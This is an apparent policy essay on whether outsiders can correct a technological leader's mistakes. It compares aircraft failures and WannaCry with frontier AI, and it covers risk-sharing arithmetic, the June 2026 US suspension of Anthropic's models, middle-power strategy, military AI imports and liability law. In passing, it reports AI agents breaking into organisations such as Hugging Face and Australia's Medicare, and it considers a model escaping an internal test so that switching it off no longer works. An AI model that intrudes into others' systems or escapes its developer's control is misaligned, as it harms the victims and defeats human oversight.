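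The NSA had no customers or foreign regulator to answer to, and it did not pay for the hospitals' repairs. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the leak to the theft of American cruise missiles and called on governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an interest in blaming the NSA, since the flaw was in its own product. Unlike the NSA, however, Microsoft depended on its customers, and on the day of the attack it took the unusual step of helping users of Windows versions it no longer supported.

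### Four features that made correction easier

Four features help to explain why outsiders managed to correct these mistakes and why they were slow.

| Feature | 737 MAX | Comet | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Two crashes | Several break-ups, with an unclear cause | Locked screens within hours |
| Power to refuse | Each country controlled its airspace | Airlines and the British government could stop flights | Hospitals could block the attack but not restrain the NSA |
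| Public findings | Signs of similarity within days, but the FAA kept its forecast private | Full report on public sale | Researchers shared their findings within hours, but the NSA had kept the flaw secret |
| Time before harm became permanent | Enough to prevent a third crash | Enough to prevent further crashes | Hours for each computer, and nobody could recall the tool |

Each case also includes a period when at least one of the features was missing and correction failed. After the Lion Air crash, other governments could refuse the MAX but lacked the information that might have led them to do so. Comet flights stopped after the Elba crash but resumed before there were any findings. In the spring of 2017, hospitals had a patch and a warning but had not yet seen a failure that showed how urgent the patch was.

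A company's dependence on customers mainly gives them the power to refuse its products. These cases suggest that this power does little good until people can see a failure and know enough about it to act. A country could ground the MAX without understanding MCAS, but Boeing's engineers had to understand it before they could make the aircraft safe.

### How AI compares

AI failures are often harder to see than a plane crash. The public usually learns within hours that an airliner is missing, but Australia did not hear of the Medicare intrusion for months. Faults that affect many people directly, such as Grok's nude images, are easier to see.

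Governments have some power to refuse an AI model, but less than they have to refuse an aircraft. A 737 cannot land in a country that has closed its airspace to that aircraft. A government can forbid local companies to use an AI model, but an agent running abroad can still reach the country's computers over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did. AI customers are in a better position than airlines, because they can often switch to another developer's model within days, while an airline may wait years for new aircraft.

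Findings about AI failures reach the public mostly when developers agree to release them. In aviation, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. Indonesia, which does not build airliners, could therefore lead an inquiry into a Boeing aircraft. A similar rule for AI would have put Australia in charge of investigating the Medicare incident and given it a right to OpenAI's records. The United States would have to agree to such a rule, and small countries would need expert help to use the records.

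How much time people have to correct a mistake depends on who has copies of the model. Grounding an aircraft removes the danger at once, because an aircraft on the ground can't crash. Switching off an AI model works almost as well if the developer holds the only copies. It doesn't work if others have copied the model, because they can keep running it, just as attackers could keep using EternalBlue after it leaked.

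| Feature | Model that a developer sells access to | Model that a developer uses only internally | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Likely if customers suffer | Only if it harms outsiders who notice | Likely, but hard to trace to the user |
| Power to refuse | Customers and regulators | Mainly the home government | Very little |
| Public findings | Partial | Only if the developer or a court releases them | Anyone can examine the model |
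| Time before harm becomes permanent | Developer can withdraw the model | Developer can switch it off unless it escapes | Nobody can recall it |

The comparison with aircraft is therefore most encouraging for models that developers sell. A model can also move from one column to another. If a thief copied the parameters of a leading model and published them, the developer's customers and regulators would at once lose most of their power over the model, just as the NSA lost control of its tool. People would then depend on luck and on whatever defences they could put in place quickly.

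### Whether these cases prove too much

A critic could object that these cases are famous partly because correction worked. Cases selected this way can't show how often people correct a leader's mistakes, and they can make a feature look useful when it isn't. Suppose 90 out of 100 mistakes are easy to see, and people correct 27 of those 90 and 3 of the 10 hidden ones. They correct 30 per cent of each kind, so visibility makes no difference. But someone who looked only at the 30 corrected mistakes would find that 27 were easy to see, and could wrongly conclude that visibility helps.

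The objection is even stronger for irrecoverable mistakes. If a mistake had left nobody able to study it, there would be no accident report or audit. MIRI could accept this whole account of the 737 MAX and still say that a superintelligence would not leave people time to learn from a first failure.

But none of the three cases was a simple success. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the second happened after the FAA knew about the fault. Comparing periods when correction failed with periods when it worked within each case, often with the same people involved, reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it, because other things also changed. For example, airlines and journalists were already suspicious of the MAX by the time of the second crash.

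Mistakes that people were slow to correct, such as leaded petrol, are a better test. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and drivers could still buy it somewhere in the world until 2021. Every government had the power to ban it, and the companies needed customers as much as Boeing does. But lead harmed children's brains gradually, in a way parents could not see, and for decades the industry paid for much of the research into lead's safety. The companies' dependence on customers did not help much to correct the mistake while customers did not know that the product was hurting them.

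## Who bears the costs when the gap widens

The leader in a technological race often collects much of the gain from taking a risk but bears only part of the loss. Companies similarly profited from leaded petrol while other people's children breathed the lead.

Suppose a leader is deciding whether to deploy a new AI model. If all goes well, the leader gains 100 and everyone else gains 50. A disaster would wipe out those gains and cost 1,000 in total, of which a tenth, or 100, would fall on the leader. If p is the chance of a disaster, then:

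the leader goes ahead if (1 − p) × 100 > p × 100, which means p < 50%

the joint interest allows it if (1 − p) × 150 > p × 1,000, which means p < 13%

If the others could decide for themselves, they would refuse any risk above about 5 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, they expect to lose 235 while the leader expects to gain 40, so the leader may go ahead even if it is honest about the danger.

The disagreement depends on how the two sides divide the gain and the loss:

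| Leader's share of the gain | Leader's share of the loss | Leader goes ahead below | Others would agree below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 13% | 13% |
| 67% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 55% | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | 71% | 3% |
| 90% | 2% | 87% | 1.5% |

When the leader's share of the loss equals its share of the gain, everybody agrees on how much risk to take. A widening gap can raise the leader's share of the gain and lower its share of the loss. A leader without close rivals can charge more for its model or keep the most profitable uses for itself, and it can use that model to defend its own computers better than anyone else can. The effect isn't certain, since a famous company also has more to lose from a scandal. This reasoning also applies poorly to a disaster that kills everyone, because the leader's own staff would die too, which gives the leader a strong selfish reason to stop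 if it believes in the danger.

Outsiders can lose in several ways, and some of them need no accident at all.

| Cost | Who usually pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accident damage | Whoever the accident hits | At once |
| Defence and repair | Anyone whose systems are exposed | For years, even without an attack |
| Loss of access | Customers, especially foreign ones | Overnight |
| Lost income or bargaining power | Workers and governments in countries without frontier developers | Over decades |

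### Accident damage, defence and repair

Hugging Face did its own repairs and investigation after the July break-in and chose not to sue. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic has paid any of the organisations that their models broke into, or how much the break-ins cost the victims. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models for vetted defenders, which is useful but is not compensation. California's lawsuit seeks court-ordered changes at OpenAI, which would help future victims more than past ones.

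The damage from attacks can be the smaller part of what they cost. Most of WannaCry's cost to England's health service was for computing rather than lost work. Organisations that nobody attacks also have to spend money on defence. If 10,000 of them each spend $5,000 on installing updates faster, they spend $50 million in total to guard against attacks that may each cost a criminal $1,000 to prepare.

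Leicht explains in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* why this spending could keep rising. In most uses of AI, a model only has to be good enough for the job. In hacking, financial trading and some other contests, one side's AI competes directly with the other's, so how good a defender has to be depends on how good the attacker is. A hospital's defences can become inadequate just because an attacker's model has improved.

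Early access to the leader's model would help defenders, but they don't all get it at the same time. Anthropic's first list of users for Mythos, in April 2026, included no companies or governments outside the United States. By late May, according to Leicht, a few American firms had a two-month head start, which they had reportedly used to strengthen their defences. A foreign bank faced the same new kind of attack without Mythos. It could have used an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, but that model would have been several months behind.

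Many governments would also struggle to decide what to defend against. Channel 24's *ООН закликає змінити розвиток ШІ* describes the first major report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, published in the summer of 2026. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate the most powerful models. They must either pay for that expertise or rely on the developer's assessment.

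### Losing access to the leader's model

In June 2026, outsiders learned how quickly they could lose a model they depended on. Anthropic was then selling the general public Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About the start of June | Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries |
| 12 June | The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
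| Late June | The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by turning the models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

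The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, that the method had exposed a few minor flaws already known to the public, and that competing models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the 19 days without the models prevented any harm.

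The episode supports the claim that a leader's home government can stop a model quickly. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. Foreign governments have no method as fast, except perhaps sabotage. But a correction has downsides too, and in this case many of them fell on people who had no part in the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but British customers still lost access to the model.

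American businesses also suffered. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, and advises companies to search their internal tools and sales systems for anything that automatically sent requests to the two models. But selected American organisations got Mythos back about a week before anyone abroad did. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. This should make another sudden shutdown less likely, though it gives foreign customers no say.

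Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration did not seriously consider its allies. It wanted to shut down the model for domestic reasons, and export controls were the strongest power it could use at short notice. If he is right, complaints from allies would have had little effect, because the order wasn't part of a negotiation with them.

Most customers probably lost little in those 19 days. They could use an older model from Anthropic or a current one from another company, and the best alternatives were only months behind. The same order would do far more damage if the alternatives were years behind, or if a country's hospitals and tax offices could not run without the model.

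### Carnegie's two variables

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that two variables should determine a middle power's strategy. The first is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. The second is how fast the frontier is advancing. Combining them gives four scenarios, Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

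In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, because it has learned to prevent distillation and keep its methods secret. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the power and motive to restrict the best models. Allied governments might negotiate limited access, but the public would get much less. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the beginnings of this in the events of June, when the government also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They say the government barred OpenAI from releasing the model publicly, whereas Gold says the White House requested a limited release. The government later dropped those restrictions too.

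The two variables also suggest which costs would weigh most on a country without a frontier developer:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Mostly the cost of learning to use AI well | Loss of access, with time to negotiate or find substitutes |
| **Fast progress** | Defence, because attackers also get powerful models quickly | Loss of access, income and bargaining power together |

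Outsiders still face some harm when the gap is small. If strong open-weight models appear soon after the leader's, nobody can cut a country off from them, but criminals get them too. A larger gap would delay criminals' access but make the country more dependent on the leader.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend seeking control over part of the supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones. They point to Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. The advice is less useful to the many countries that have no such part to control, and a threat to withhold supplies weakens each time it is used. A government that starts now might also be unable to build an industry before the race ends.

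### Lost income and bargaining power

Some outsiders could lose ground even if no model malfunctions and nobody cuts off their access. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) fears a repeat of the nineteenth century, when industrial countries became much richer than the rest. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) distinguishes a "capability gap" in how well countries can use AI from a "vulnerability gap" in who suffers from the disruption. "Capability" here does not refer to how much the leader's technology can do.

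The gaps in AI use and income are already wide. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, but only about 5 per cent do in many poor ones. In Asia and the Pacific, about a quarter of the population is offline, and fewer than one in five people in rural areas can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. Average income in Singapore is nearly 200 times that in Afghanistan.

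Richer countries can also afford to help the people who lose out. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation by UNDP's chief economist for the region, contrasts rich countries that pay for retraining with countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines, where vulnerable industries face job losses and the government has less money to respond. Women's jobs are more exposed than men's. In one sample, AI could automate much of the work in 4.7 per cent of women's jobs, compared with 2.4 per cent of men's. Countries that host data centres for foreign companies may have to cope with the extra demand for electricity while earning little from the AI.

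These findings describe who is exposed more than who has already been harmed. UNDP says that employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 5 per cent in the most exposed occupations, but Schellekens notes that his results on young workers rely on American data, so they can't show that workers in poorer countries have lost more. Much of the difference between countries would exist without AI, so the test of AI's effect will be whether growth rates diverge from now on.

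A country can become richer and still lose bargaining power. Leicht says that American industry insiders and some policymakers talk as if they expect growth of at least 5 per cent a year. Suppose the leader's economy grows at 5 per cent a year, while a follower that starts at the same size grows at 2 per cent. After 20 years the follower's economy is 49 per cent larger than it was, but only 56 per cent as large as the leader's. If the follower used to provide 3 per cent of the leading developer's revenue, it might now provide about 1.7 per cent, so threatening to close its market would put less pressure on the developer. A wider gap can therefore cost the follower money and also make the next mistake harder to correct.

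Leicht concedes that life in such a country might be good by today's standards, with some of the leader's discoveries arriving late. He thinks people underestimate how much they would be missing. He also thinks the country would have no say in what the leading countries did and might have to submit to their military power. His argument assumes that progress continues, that the frontier keeps a clear advantage and that American companies keep most of the gains. If any of these assumptions fails, the follower's position would be much better.

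*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a choice between "dependency and weakness" for states behind the United States and China. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems gives their owners a way to exploit it, for instance by restricting service or stealing data, while a state that refuses them falls behind. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, so most states could not build a competitive system alone.

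*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and others pool their money and research. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models. If ten countries split the bill evenly, each would pay $12.5 billion a year. Leicht also warns against the cheaper option of protecting weak domestic models from competition. Local businesses would then have to use worse tools than their foreign rivals, and might soon need protection themselves.

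### States that import military AI

In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. They relied on Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk had decided not to activate it in the area. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) uses this case to show what can happen when a country's armed forces depend on a foreign company.

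A state that buys military AI also gets its developer's assumptions, including what data to train the system on and which tasks it should refuse. The buyer may be unable to check any of them. India has a similar problem with the Rafale fighter jets it bought from France. France kept the source code of the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any major change, even to add its own weapons.

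Inherited assumptions can cause errors that the seller never sees. Suppose a developer trains a system to recognise military vehicles in one region, where it wrongly labels 1 civilian vehicle in 100 as military. In the buyer's country, where the lorries and roads are different, it mislabels 4 in 100. If the system looks at 5,000 civilian vehicles there, it will mislabel 200 of them instead of 50. The people in those vehicles suffer the worst harm. The buyer is answerable for what its own armed forces do, but Gupta says buyers often lack adequate legal recourse against errors in the systems.

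The seller's government can make things worse. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had tried to restrict some military and surveillance uses of its models. Anthropic could challenge the decision in an American court, and one court temporarily sided with it. Gupta points out that a foreign military customer would have no such remedy if the US government told the company to stop serving it. She also worries that a supplier could secretly slow a system down or make it less accurate. She doesn't claim this has happened, but a buyer would struggle to tell it from an ordinary fault.

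Choosing a Chinese supplier would not solve the problem, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. Building a system at home would solve only part of it, since, according to Gupta, 90 per cent of the computing India uses for AI runs on American servers. A war between other countries can even harm bystanders, as when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers from many countries.

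### Making the leader pay

In the opening example, the leader loses 100 in a disaster and others lose 900. A law that makes the leader compensate its victims shifts some of that 900 to the leader and changes the decision.

| Rule or circumstance | Leader's expected loss in a disaster | Leader goes ahead below |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 100 | 50% |
| Leader compensates others in full | 1,000 | 9% |
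| Leader pays half of others' losses | 550 | 15% |
| Full compensation, but victims trace only a third of disasters to the leader | 400 | 20% |
| Full compensation, but the leader has only 300 to lose | 300 | 25% |

Full compensation makes the leader slightly more cautious than is best for the joint interest, because the leader pays the whole loss but gets only two-thirds of the gain. The joint interest allows 13 per cent. This excess caution is a small problem compared with those in the last two rows. In practice, the law fails mostly because victims can't identify who harmed them, can't make that party pay, or claim more money than it has.

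One of the strictest rules in international law covers objects that fall from space. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. This rule, known as absolute liability, suits cases where the victim can't inspect the technology, because the victim doesn't have to show what went wrong. It also covers private launches, which gives governments a reason to supervise launch companies.

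On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across hundreds of kilometres. Canadian and American teams searched the area for months. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars but claimed just over 6 million, because it asked only for the extra costs of the operation. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

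Canada therefore recovered half of its claim and about a fifth of its costs, after more than three years. Few victims will have a better case, since everyone knew whose satellite it was, the treaty did not require proof of negligence, and Canada had a powerful ally. But decisions by the treaty's commission are binding only if both states have agreed that they will be. It was also arguable whether the cost of searching for debris counted as "damage", which the treaty applies to injury and harm to property. Victims of an AI break-in would face the same argument, because much of their expense goes on finding out what the intruder touched.

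A nuclear accident can cause more damage than the plant's operator could pay for. Many countries make the operator liable without proof of fault but limit what it has to pay. In the United States, plant operators buy insurance and promise to contribute to a common fund after an accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses. The limit makes the industry insurable and gives victims a reliable source of money, but an operator pays no more for the worst accidents than for moderately bad ones.

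Even without a cap on its liability, a company may be unable to pay for an accident. Japan sets no cap, and the official estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident is more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The plant's owner, Tepco, could not have paid that and survived. The government took control of the company and lent it money for compensation, so other power companies, their customers and taxpayers shared the cost. The Soviet Union paid nothing to foreign victims of the Chernobyl accident because it had not joined either of the international agreements on nuclear liability. Britain compensated its own sheep farmers for restrictions on selling contaminated animals.

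AI developers are richer than most power companies but could cause larger losses. Bove puts Anthropic's private-market value at roughly $1 trillion. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. If a model from a developer worth $1 trillion helped someone start a pandemic of that size, selling the whole company at that value would cover about 7 per cent of the loss, and nobody would pay that price after such a disaster. Raising a penalty above what the company is worth adds no deterrence, which is a reason to require precautions before the model is deployed.

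Governments could require AI developers to buy insurance or set up a common fund like the one for the American nuclear industry. A fund would pay victims even if the developer responsible went bankrupt, and it would give rivals a financial reason to watch one another. But if six developers shared every loss equally, the leader in the example would pay only 150 of the 900 that others lost, and would accept a risk of up to 29 per cent. The fund would therefore need to charge careless developers more, which requires somebody who can judge how careless each developer is.

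Existing law doesn't fit the incidents of 2026 well. The EU's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove negligence by the maker, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. But companies can't claim under these rules, so the rules would not have helped Hugging Face. They also might not cover a model that escapes from an internal test, because it may never have reached the market. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but later withdrew it.

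When harm crosses borders, the victim's bargaining power often matters as much as its legal rights. Canada got some compensation from the Soviet Union, while the Marshall Islands' tribunal could pay less than 0.2 per cent of what it awarded for land claims. An AI liability treaty modelled on the space convention would give small states a clearer claim, but the leader's government would have to sign it before anyone knew how expensive it would be. The space powers accepted such a rule for themselves, perhaps because falling debris seemed rare and each of them could also be a victim.

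### What followers gain from a leader

Leaders also create benefits they can't charge for. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the total value of their innovations since the late 1940s. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, because rivals copied the innovations and prices fell.

If AI followed that pattern, a leader that gained 100 in the opening example would create about 4,500 for everyone together. With the same possible loss of 1,000, risks of up to 82 per cent would then be in the joint interest. A leader that stopped at 50 per cent would be too cautious, and others would have good reason to want it to go faster.

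There is some evidence of such benefits. Distillation lets followers build good models cheaply, and anyone can download some of those models for free. Nearly 70 per cent of the 1.2 billion people who took up AI in its first three years live in developing countries, but so do more than four-fifths of the world's people. According to UNDP's report, quoted in Castanet's *AI's impact could worsen gaps between world's rich and poor*, AI can "help latecomers catch up". UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If that lasted for ten years, the region's economy would be about a fifth larger than it would otherwise be. Schellekens stresses that estimates of such gains vary enormously.

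Followers can also learn from others' failures, as Boeing could from the crashes of the Comet airliner. A health ministry that buys an AI system a year late can avoid the faults that early buyers discovered. But other people have already been harmed by these failures, and followers can learn from them only if the leader or an investigator publishes what went wrong.

Nordhaus's figure is an average for past innovations in one country, and it depends on competitors being able to copy. A widening gap usually means that they are copying less successfully, so the leader may keep much more than 2 per cent. Even if the leader keeps only a small share, the rest may not be divided fairly. In the past, poor countries often got new technologies eventually but used them much less per person than rich countries did.

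The losses can also reach people who don't get the benefits. A farmer needs electricity, a connection and some training to profit from an AI adviser, but an AI-assisted attack on her bank can cost her money even if she has never used AI. A government can refuse to buy the leader's model, or wait until others have found its faults, but it can still be harmed by an agent that somebody runs abroad.
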